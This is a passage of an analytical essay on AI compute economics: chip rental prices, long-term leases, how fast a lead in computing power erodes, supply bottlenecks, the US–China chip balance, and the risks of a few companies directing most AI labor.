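Scarcity makes renting chips much more expensive. A rack of 72 chips costs $1.9 million a year at $3 an hour per chip, the rate Ontiveros and colleagues use for ordinary cloud leases. At the late-November B300 price of $10.85 an hour, it would cost $6.8 million. The small company still gets its chips, but it pays much of what it earns to the company renting them out.

Companies that own many chips are also willing to rent them to small developers. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a startup that builds open-weight models, pays SpaceX $150 million a month for chips in the same complex that Anthropic uses. Anthropic will soon pay about 20 times as much, so an open rental market lets new developers in without making them equal in size.

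A free model is also less help to a small company when, as Ord notes, it needs a lot of computation to perform well.

### Developers and chip owners

A few developers can control most chip use even when chip ownership is spread widely, and the reverse is also possible. Two developers could rent 80% of the world's chips from dozens of owners and so decide what most of the chips do. Or 20 equally good developers could each rent 5% from the same five owners, in which case no developer would be dominant, but all of them would depend on those five.

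Equal models push the industry toward the second case. They may even let chip owners do without the developers, because an owner with a good enough open-weight model, or a license like Microsoft's, can sell AI services itself. The companies that own the chips would then be the ones using them, and at the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the total.

Scarcity rent wouldn't necessarily increase the large owners' share of chips. An owner with 1,000 chips earns the same extra income per chip as one with a million, so if both spend it all on new chips, they grow at the same rate. The large owners increase their share only if they can borrow more cheaply or reserve more of the future supply.

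Suppliers might take some of the rent from all of them. Nishball and colleagues calculated that a cloud company needed $4.92 an hour for each of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips to earn its usual return. Customers should be willing to pay up to $12.25, because at that price the chip would give them as much computation per dollar as a GB300. Nvidia could have captured much of the difference by raising its price. Nishball and colleagues think it held back partly to avoid trouble with competition authorities and partly to keep customers from switching to other chips. Memory makers were less restrained, and their prices rose sixfold in a year. Patel expects the rest of the supply chain to raise its prices too, though slowly.

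SpaceX's lease to Anthropic illustrates what equal models could change. SpaceX rents out the chips because Anthropic can earn more from them. If Grok became as good as Claude and attracted as many customers, SpaceX could earn that money itself. It could give notice on the first agreement in January 2027 and have those chips back by early April.

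## How long does a lead in computing power last?

A company with more chips than anyone else loses most of its lead within a year or two if it stops buying. It may stay ahead for much longer if it can keep outbuying its rivals, because new chip factories and power plants take years to build. AI models also need less and less computation for the same work. This lets companies with fewer chips do more with them, but it rarely helps them catch up with a rival that makes the same efficiency gains.

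### Chips in hand and chips on order

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, if a company held half the capacity and then bought no more chips, its share would halve roughly every seven months, falling to about 15% after one year and 4% after two.

Most companies neither stop buying nor keep up exactly. If a company starts with a share s of the world's capacity and takes a share p of everything added afterwards, and the total grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years

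share = p + (s − p) ÷ gᵗ

| Company | Starting share | Share of new capacity | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops buying | 50% | 0% | 15% | 4% |
| Slows down | 50% | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| Keeps pace | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Newcomer | 0% | 50% | 35% | 46% |

The starting share of computing power soon stops mattering, and each company's share ends up close to its share of purchases. After about eight months, the newcomer overtakes the company that slows down. To keep pace, the third company has to buy 2.4 times as much computing power in the first year as it already owns.

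A lead in existing chips lasts longer when total computing power grows more slowly. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales of computing power have in Epoch AI's data, the company that stopped buying would still have 20% of it after one year and 8% after two.

Growth may slow further. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 90 to 100 gigawatts in 2029, on top of a little over 200 at the end of 2028. A company that held half the power at that point and then stopped adding more would still have about a third of it a year later. If the new chips did three times as much per watt as the old ones, its share of computing power would be closer to a fifth.

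Patel's own firm, SemiAnalysis, now expects a downturn before then. 快科技's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites its forecast that worldwide spending on AI chips will fall 28% in 2028, to $758 billion. Buyers could still add more computing power than the year before, because newer chips do more per dollar. But the chips that companies already own would shrink more slowly as a share of total computing power.

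### How long the chips themselves last

These growth rates already include improvements in chips, so we shouldn't count those improvements again. The rates may still understate how fast an old fleet falls behind at running agents. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a fleet that started with half of the world's capacity and didn't grow would have 11% after one year and 2% after two.

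Old chips have kept working and earning money for longer than many people expected. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that the usual estimate of a chip's useful life was three to five years, until rents for four-year-old H100s began to rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that customers were renewing H100 leases at the same price they had agreed to two or three years earlier, with some renewals running to 2028.

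A chip that lasts six years instead of three brings its owner more income but hardly affects who is ahead in computing power. If total computing power grows 3.4-fold a year, all the chips that existed three years ago provide only about 2.5% of today's total.

Keeping old chips can limit a company's computing power if it has no spare electricity for new ones. By Patel's figures, a full 100-megawatt site has three to five times the output once its owner replaces the old chips with the newest generation. The site is therefore a more durable asset than the chips inside it. Patel puts the life of a data center at 15 to 20 years and that of a power plant at about 30.

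### What could make a buying lead last

How long it takes to get more computing power depends on which part of the supply chain has run out. The lead times below are Epoch AI's estimates from 2025.

| Way to get more | Lead time | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Rent existing chips | Almost none | Cloud companies with chips to spare |
| Buy chips | About 6 months | Nvidia and other chip designers |
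| Build a data center | 1–2 years | Cloud companies and builders |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years | The same, with utilities and turbine makers |
| Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years | TSMC, which makes most advanced chips |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years | TSMC and a few others |

These delays limit how fast the world's total computing power can grow, but a rival with enough money can still outbid the leader for new chips. The leader can therefore keep buying more chips than its rivals only if it has reserved the supply or can pay more for it.

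For most of 2026, buyers had reserved nearly all new capacity in contracts of up to five years, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Large AI developers and hyperscalers could finance such contracts more easily than smaller companies, and the market for leases under three years almost stopped. A long contract often covers 50 to 100 megawatts, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. SemiAnalysis also found that the big developers were renewing their leases on older chips, which kept those chips from returning to the market.

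About $448 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments falls due before the end of 2030. At $13 million per megawatt a year, this would rent between eight and nine gigawatts for four years, or about 4% of the 200 gigawatts that Patel expects the world to have by the end of 2028. The comparison is rough, since some of the money pays for things other than rent. A contract guarantees a fixed amount of computing power, which becomes a smaller share of the world's total as that total grows. To keep its share, Anthropic would have to keep signing contracts of this size or larger.

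xAI built the first part of its Colossus data center in 122 days, but most projects of that size take one to two years. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will probably take four to five years. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Companies can shorten the wait by using the first buildings while they finish the rest.

Local opposition could make existing sites more valuable. Patel expects state restrictions on data centers to reduce supply and raise costs. A company that already has land, permits and a grid connection could then keep upgrading its chips while a newcomer waited for permission to build.

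**Chips and memory.** The supply of AI chips grew quickly partly because factories could switch over from other products. Less capacity is now left to switch, at least for memory. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. After that, even taking all the remaining DRAM from phones and laptops would increase AI's supply by only 45%. Any further growth has to come from new factories or from fitting more memory onto each silicon wafer. TSMC's Arizona factory was expected to take about three years to build, and permits can add several more years.

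Chip factories print their finest circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive. ASML depends on mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Patel expects about 100 of the most advanced machines in 2030, and says Zeiss didn't think earlier in 2026 that it would need to make mirrors for that many.

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that this bottleneck will last. By his estimate, $6 billion of investment in chip factories yields a gigawatt of new chips every year, and each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year. Over five years the chips would bring in more than $1 trillion, so someone should be willing to pay for more mirrors. Dylan Patel agrees that the money will eventually lead to more mirrors. But he thinks suppliers respond slowly to demand from several steps down the supply chain, and he doubts that anyone will fund a rapid expansion in the next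 two years. If he is right, companies that have already ordered will keep their advantage until about the end of the decade.

Patel expects about $2 trillion of AI investment in 2027, while the leading developers' revenue will be in the hundreds of billions. They can't pay for that expansion themselves, so their ability to buy more computing power than rivals depends on investors, lenders and landlords staying confident in the expansion.

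Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in computing power would slow for all AI developers, because investors prefer to put in money in stages and check the results, and because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had $1 trillion worth of computing power around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the delays to push that back to about 2035. The slowdown hasn't appeared yet. OpenAI's spending on computing is now growing threefold a year, up from 2.2-fold in 2025.

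### Enough computing power, or as much as a rival?

Better software and smaller models keep reducing the computation a given task requires. How much this erodes the advantage of having a lot of computing power depends on whether someone with little of it needs to do a particular job or outdo someone else.

Suppose a company has 1% of the world's computing power, enough to run 10,000 AI workers of today's ability, and never buys another chip. Each year, the computation needed for each worker falls by two-thirds, the rate Patel uses, and the world's total computing power grows 3.4-fold.

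| Year | Company's AI workers | World's AI workers | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10,000 | 1 million | 1% |
| 1 | 30,000 | 10 million | 0.3% |
| 2 | 90,000 | 104 million | 0.09% |
| 3 | 270,000 | 1.1 billion | 0.03% |

If the company wanted the workers to process insurance claims, after three years it has far more than it needs, and its share doesn't matter. If it is racing a larger company to find a drug, it has fallen much further behind. Some needs look absolute but are relative. For example, last year's model may be enough to defend a bank's network only until attackers start using this year's.

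The savings are also on last year's level of ability, while the best models keep getting more expensive to run. Second Thoughts reports paying Anthropic and OpenAI $200 a month each for agents. It expects the same abilities to cost $20 a month within a year, but expects its spending to rise anyway because better models will be available by then.

Some of what last year's best models could do no longer requires a data center. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag is probably longer than benchmarks suggest, since open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones. A single card can also run very few agents at once. Home users are also affected by the big developers' purchases, which contribute to a memory shortage that is raising the price of laptops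 and phones.

A person or small business can therefore expect to run something close to today's best models on their own hardware before long. This limits the power that owners of large computing fleets have over anyone with a fixed job to do, but it helps the owners' competitors much less.

### Is computing power really scarce?

A lead in buying chips matters most when rivals can't get them at any reasonable price. Epoch AI's case for scarcity is that demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for supply. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, as has an estimate for all providers by the research firm Exponential View.

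These counts are a flawed measure of demand because they are also limited by how many tokens companies can supply. If providers processed ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, while their capacity to run any given model grew 3.4-fold, they must have switched to smaller or more efficient models or put idle chips to work. The counts also mix cheap input tokens with expensive output tokens, and prices changed over the period.

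Epoch AI also estimated demand from companies where staff already use AI heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens a day each. Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 of tokens a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as these employees, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Nvidia's newest chips could supply between 500 million and 20 billion.

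The ranges for supply and demand overlap too much to tell when a shortage would begin. With the highest demand and the lowest supply, demand was already eight times supply. But if demand started at its lowest and supply was at its highest, demand would take more than four years to catch up with supply, even growing tenfold a year.

Rental prices are more direct evidence, and they rose for most of 2026. The price of a one-year H100 lease went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. By April, the newer B200 cost $4.08 an hour, up 48% in 60 days (Tunguz, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, 2026). But most chips are rented under private contracts, and published prices differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the typical advertised price in mid-October was $3.53, 29% more than customers actually paid. With so much capacity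 committed to five-year contracts, a few urgent buyers could also push up the price of what was left.

AI companies rationed computing power too. Anthropic lowered its usage limits at peak hours, and OpenAI canceled products. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google cut the computing power allocated to a team led by Noam Shazeer, a researcher it had paid $2.7 billion to bring back. Shazeer soon left for OpenAI. AI chips are probably scarce if even Google, which owns the most, had to limit what one of its best-known researchers could use.

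Rationing is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than it seems, because a company that sells subscriptions at a flat price has to limit heavy users even when chips are plentiful, and every research organization turns down some projects.

### The market in late 2026

Rental prices began to fall in the autumn. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, and SpaceX is offering them to new tenants at about $5, 23% below the market price. Those chips were only about 4% of the computing power Anthropic had at the start of the year, so giving them up doesn't mean the company is shrinking.

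SemiAnalysis found that rents on new B300 and GB300 contracts fell 10% in November, the first monthly drop it had seen. It attributes the fall to new supply and says demand is still strong. Nvidia and its partners are adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX is building three gigawatts for the short-term market. New American export rules have also freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers were renting. Buyers can now reserve up to 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027.

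This gives smaller developers some access to computing power, but not much. The three sources total about four gigawatts, compared with the 50 that Patel expects the world to add in 2027. Most of the rest may already be under long contracts.

Large clusters may also still be scarce. Elon Musk said that rents were still rising for big clusters with fast networks, and falling only for those with fewer than 5,000 chips and slower connections. Musk has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX rents out big clusters. But 华尔街见闻 reports that SpaceX is also trying to rent GB300 chips from other companies to run Grok, as long as they are already switched on. A developer that needs one enormous cluster for training could still be unable to get it, even if developers that only want to run a finished model can find chips easily.

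### If there is a glut

If chips became plentiful, having reserved them would no longer be an advantage, because any developer with money could rent what it needed within days. The leader would still have more chips and could run more agents in a race to a discovery, but a rival could rent many chips for a short time. At $10 an hour per chip, renting the 40 racks that the Navier–Stokes run might have needed would cost about $2.5 million for 88 hours.

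Long contracts would become a burden if computing power got cheaper. Suppose a developer has leased five gigawatts for five years at $13 million per megawatt a year, and the market price then falls to $8 million. The developer pays $25 billion a year more than a newcomer would for the same capacity. With the same budget, the newcomer could rent 63% more capacity.

Some developers may already have this problem on a small scale. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers see AI startups quietly looking for other tenants for chips they have committed to.

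A lead bought with debt is even more fragile, because rents can fall while repayments stay the same. Suppose a company borrows $50 million to build a megawatt of capacity and repays about $12 million a year for five years. It earns $20 million in the first year, and its income then drops by 30% a year as newer chips arrive.

| Year | Rental income | Debt payment | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $12 million | $8 million |
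| 2 | $14 million | $12 million | $2 million |
| 3 | $9.8 million | $12 million | −$2.2 million |
| 4 | $6.9 million | $12 million | −$5.1 million |
| 5 | $4.8 million | $12 million | −$7.2 million |

After the second year, the company's rental income no longer covers its payments, even before the costs of electricity and staff. Its savings from the first two years run out during the fifth year. An owner that had paid cash would be disappointed with the investment but could keep the chips running.

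Whoever took the risk of lower prices bears the loss. A cloud company with a five-year tenant can match its loan to the lease, as SemiAnalysis explains, so the tenant bears most of the risk as long as it can pay. SpaceX bears more of the risk because its large tenants can leave with 90 days' notice. Investors seem most worried about the smaller cloud companies, many of which have borrowed heavily. Shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell 11% on the day SemiAnalysis reported that prices were cooling.

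After a bankruptcy, lenders would sell the chips or rent them out cheaply. The most likely buyers would be companies with cash and empty data-center space, such as Google or Meta. A glut could therefore make computing power cheaper for everyone but leave fewer companies owning it.

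## Does a country with more chips win if its rival's models are as good?

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about seven times as many AI workers. That lead would matter most in software, AI research and other work that needs little besides chips. It would matter less in manufacturing, where China has strengths in robots, devices and electricity. Most other countries can download good models for free but have too few chips to run them on a large scale.

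### One good model and a whole economy

Lennart Heim wrote the RAND commentary in spring 2025, when Chinese models were catching up despite American limits on chip exports. Heim argued that this didn't mean the limits had failed:

1. Developers use only a fraction of their computing power to train their best model. A country with far fewer chips can therefore still train a competitive one.
2. The shortage hurts in other ways. The country can support fewer leading developers, train fewer models at once, try fewer ideas and serve fewer users.
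3. A tenfold lead in computing power therefore means about ten times as many AI employees, in fields from drug discovery to logistics.
4. Their work makes the economy stronger, so the advantage grows over time.

Heim compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with only a few lines can still make one flagship product, but it has higher costs and reaches fewer customers.

According to Patel, the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos model took less than 200 megawatts for about two months, roughly a tenth of the power the company had. Patel puts most leading Chinese developers at only 100 to 200 megawatts in total, with ByteDance the main exception. One of them could attempt a run of that size, but only by pausing nearly all its other computing work for two months.

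Heim expected export controls to hurt more as training runs grew, because matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Training on Chinese chips has also been difficult. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia's. The Chinese company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

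The tenfold figure is the weakest part of Heim's argument. Heim put the US share of the world's AI computing power at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1.

### National shares since then

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. The US share was about seven times China's. An earlier count of large clusters, Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, put China's share at 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that such counts include only verified Chinese systems, so China's true share could be higher.

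China's share also depends on whether we count the computing power its companies own or what they can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the share at about 14%, counting smuggled chips and chips rented in other countries.

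| What is counted | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing power (RAND) | 2025 | 77% | 12% |
| Large AI clusters (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Computing power added since 2022, by destination (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Computing power owned, without smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | – | just over 5% |
| Computing power available, including rented chips (ChinaTalk) | About the end of 2025 | – | about 14% |

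The American figures don't measure how many AI workers serve the American economy, because customers all over the world use models that run in American data centers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it.

According to Patel, China's share of the world's new AI capacity, measured by power, has fallen from 30% to 35% in 2022 to less than 10% now, while the United States' share has risen from 45% to 50% to about 70%. Patel attributes this partly to export controls and partly to American investors, who are more willing to bet on startups.

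### Where China gets its chips

ChinaTalk estimated China's computing power from each source.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

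ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power China's models would need, and again got about 2.8 million.

More than a third of this computing power is outside China. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains. But the United States could change the rules, so China has less control over these chips than over those at home.

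Smuggling may be larger than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the computing power inside China, and about as much as xAI had at the time. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

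These totals probably understate how many AI workers China could run. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which do arithmetic slowly and so count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running models. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's total to about 4.1 million.

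### Chips the United States allows China to buy

American policy could change China's position faster than Chinese factories can. The United States now allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but exporters must show that American customers won't lose supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Chinese companies also need their government's approval before they buy. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, reported in spring 2026 that Nvidia appeared to have sold no H200s in China.

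The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those chips alone would also exceed ChinaTalk's total from all sources.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much. If the United States also sold China more advanced chips, it would add about twice as much.

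### What China can make itself

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI. These will provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship.

Even that output depends on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and most of the rest will use up foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before export controls tightened in December 2024. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

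The gap is smaller for running models, where memory bandwidth matters more. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip may offer as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. China's main problem is that it can't make enough of these chips.

China's data centers are also much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 by early 2028. The site now has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

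Forecasts for the end of the decade differ widely. Patel expects China to have at most 30 gigawatts in 2028, when the world will have over 200, but thinks it could plausibly add 50 gigawatts in 2029. Because most of the chips would be Chinese, those 50 gigawatts would provide only about as much computing power as 20 gigawatts of American chips. China would then add about 31% of the world's new computing power that year if Patel's forecast of 90 to 100 new gigawatts worldwide includes China's 50, and about 17% if it doesn't.

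Epoch AI is much less optimistic about China than Patel. It estimates that Huawei would make only 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, even if Chinese memory production grew very quickly. At the Horinger site's ratio of computing power to electricity, Patel's 50 gigawatts would require about 24 million in 2029. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which widens the gap. Patel's figure includes some foreign chips and Epoch AI's covers only Huawei, but China would need a lot of imports or strong growth from other chip designers to close the gap.

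### Could China pool its chips?

A country with fewer chips could still compete for the best model by putting most of them into one project. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, considers this possibility in *Why America Wins*. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%.

In the scenario, China puts 10% of the world's computing power into a national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. Although the US has five times as much computing power as China overall, its largest project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's. As a result, China stays only three to six months behind through 2028, though it never fully catches up.

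Pooling chips in a national project would help China train a better model but leave it with fewer chips for everything else. China would have 5% of the world's computing power left for other work, while the United States would have 55% to 60%. Outside the two countries' leading projects, the American advantage would rise from 5:1 to at least 11:1. By Patel's figures, China's chips were still divided among many companies in August 2026.

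The AI Futures Project also considers whether China could make up for fewer chips with more researchers. In its model, AI systems equal to 1,000 times the existing research staff speed up progress only 25-fold, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The project concludes that having two to four times as many researchers would hardly help China. But if each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, then by these figures four times as many would make progress about 1.9 times as fast, which could offset a good part of a twofold gap between the largest projects.

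The forecast also depends on timing. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, before China can make enough chips of its own. The project agrees that China will be in a strong position if that period comes in the 2030s, although strict export controls could delay China's self-sufficiency in chips until the late 2030s.

### The case for adoption

Critics of the focus on chips think countries will gain more from using AI widely than from having the most computing power. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI economy into eight layers. China is ahead in raw materials, energy and connected devices. The United States and its allies are ahead in semiconductors, cloud computing and software applications, and slightly ahead in communications networks. The two sides are about equal in models.

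China has the industrial base to use AI in physical work. Graylin reports that the country installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Its government wants AI applications, agents and devices to reach more than 70% of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Goujon and colleagues note that these targets are vague and hard to measure.

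If factories matter as much as AI labor, China's industrial lead could cancel out the American lead in chips. By the harmonic mean used earlier, a country with seven units of AI labor and one of factory capacity produces the same as a country with one unit of AI labor and seven of factory capacity. China's lead in factories is probably less than sevenfold, and the calculation doesn't apply to software or AI research.

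AI in factories still needs chips, but China could use a larger share of its chips there. If the United States has seven units of computing power to China's one and uses 10% of its computing power for industry, China can match that by using 70% of its own. It could do this in one or two sectors, but not across the whole economy.

Small models could help China more because they run on chips inside phones, cars and robots, which the national totals leave out. Graylin says some of Alibaba's small Qwen models run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier.

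Cheap electricity lets China run inefficient chips at a reasonable cost, but Epoch AI forecasts that China will run short of memory and advanced chips, not power. Leading Chinese developers also describe their limited access to computing power as a core constraint, according to Goujon and colleagues.

Armed forces may also gain more from adopting AI quickly than from having the newest model. Graylin cites reports that the United States planned recent operations in Iran with a 20-month-old Claude model, partly because security approval can take more than a year. Running more copies of a model would do little for a military planner still waiting for approval, but would help much more with finding software flaws.

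Revenue doesn't show which country uses AI more. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, which looks consistent with China's share of chips. But Graylin reports that Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use, so they could be doing a similar amount of work.

### Is a downloaded Chinese model a source of Chinese power?

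Heim argues that a shortage of chips limits China's influence abroad because the country can't serve many foreign customers. Open-weight models partly get around this, because users supply the chips. Four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, and people had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times, according to Graylin.

China has little control over its AI models once people have downloaded them. The Chinese developer can't shut them off or see how people use them, and it may earn nothing. Graylin gives the example of Cursor, a coding tools company that built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor decides how to use that model and where to run it. Many users also run Chinese models on Nvidia's chips, so they still depend on an American supplier.

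China can still benefit in less direct ways. A customer who uses a free Chinese model may spend less on Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which leaves those companies less money for chips. Some Chinese developers already adapt their models to Chinese chips, and Graylin expects China to eventually sell the two together. Chinese developers could also stop publishing new models, leaving existing users with versions that would soon fall behind.

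Widespread use of Chinese models therefore gives China influence, but not the power that comes from owning the chips. That could change if Chinese chips became good and plentiful enough to export. Goujon and colleagues also point out that China's strategy depends on access to foreign markets, which the United States and its allies could restrict.

The American approach has the opposite weakness. Because Anthropic controls who can use its models, it can lose customers' trust by cutting them off. Goujon and colleagues describe how export controls forced it to suspend Fable 5 for everyone days after launch, when someone found a way around the model's safeguards. The suspension made open-weight models more attractive to companies and governments that feared losing access again.

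### Countries with neither leading models nor many chips

A country with few chips can still use an open-weight model for important tasks. A tax office could run one on a few of its own server racks, and no foreign company could withdraw it. But to use the model across its whole economy, the country would have to rent chips, and their owner could refuse to renew the lease.

Even a small share of the world's chips could do a lot of work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have 21 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2031, about 5% of the world's total. Dwarkesh Patel roughly estimates that each gigawatt could support the equivalent of a million white-collar workers, which would give Europe 21 million AI workers. They could greatly help European hospitals and governments, but Europe would still be far behind in any race that depends on having the most computing power.

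Hosting data centers doesn't by itself give a country control over the chips in them. Chinese companies, for example, rent chips in data centers in Malaysia and decide what to run on them. The host country can cut off the electricity or change the law, but that would also drive away future investment.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed a bargain in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A country would offer a developer such as Anthropic a place to build a data center of perhaps a gigawatt within one to two years. In return, the developer would promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. The developer would gain computing power and some protection against local opposition to data centers at home.

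Countries haven't yet won such terms. Leicht says the United Arab Emirates struggled even to get American permission to import the chips, so it couldn't ask for much else. Norway negotiated before access to the best models became an urgent concern, and OpenAI later withdrew from part of that project. Britain agreed to a technology partnership with the United States, but the Americans then brought food standards into the talks. OpenAI backed away from its planned British data center, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

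Leicht therefore prefers agreements with the developers themselves. A company that has invested billions of dollars in a foreign data center has a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions on that country. But such agreements protect only ordinary commercial access. They wouldn't have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown, which affected Americans too. Access to the most sensitive models would also require shared security standards.

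Some countries have more bargaining power because AI companies need what they make. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, Germany has Zeiss's mirrors, and South Korea has Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory chips. Leicht thinks supplying essential parts gives such countries a more lasting role than building slightly worse models would. A country might not even be able to stay only four months behind the best models if the leaders stopped releasing theirs, since followers learn a lot from studying them.

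The remaining option is for several countries to build a leading model together, which Leicht estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is less than Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments, and a group including Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia could afford it. But Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would now pay its share for a project with no clear customers. Even if the project succeeded, its members would need many more chips for their workers and companies to use the model as widely as Americans use theirs.

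## What dangers follow from concentrated computing power, and what could governments do?

If a few companies or governments directed most of the world's AI workers, they could deny that labor to others or use it for plans that most people would refuse to carry out. Having several equally good models would make it easier to change suppliers, but it wouldn't help outsiders see what a company does with its own chips. The main AI laws focus on how much computation a developer used to train a model rather than how many copies the developer runs.

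### A few companies directing most AI labor

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that the leading AI companies could control a large part of the world's mental labor. The argument runs as follows:

1. Other companies and governments come to depend on AI workers.
2. Most of those workers run on chips that a few companies direct.
3. Anyone those companies refuse to serve can't find enough replacements.
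4. The companies can therefore do great harm by withdrawing their labor.

An AI company could cut off a country's access to its AI, which Carvalho compares to launching a national strike against that country. It could also hurt a particular business by denying it access. Carvalho considers the worst version of this danger unlikely, and says it depends on how hard it is to catch up with the best models.

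Rivals with equally good models weaken the third step only if they have chips to spare. Suppose company A runs 50 million AI workers and its rivals run another 50 million. Company A then stops serving a country that used five million. The rivals can replace all five million if 10% of their capacity is free. With only 2% free, they can replace one million, and the country must outbid other customers for the other four million.

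In Carvalho's scenario, AI companies also expand into other industries. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, which helps the companies buy businesses in fields such as energy and logistics. The companies and governments then become partners because of security concerns. A company without the best model could follow the same path if its rivals couldn't get enough chips to compete.

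### One flaw in millions of workers

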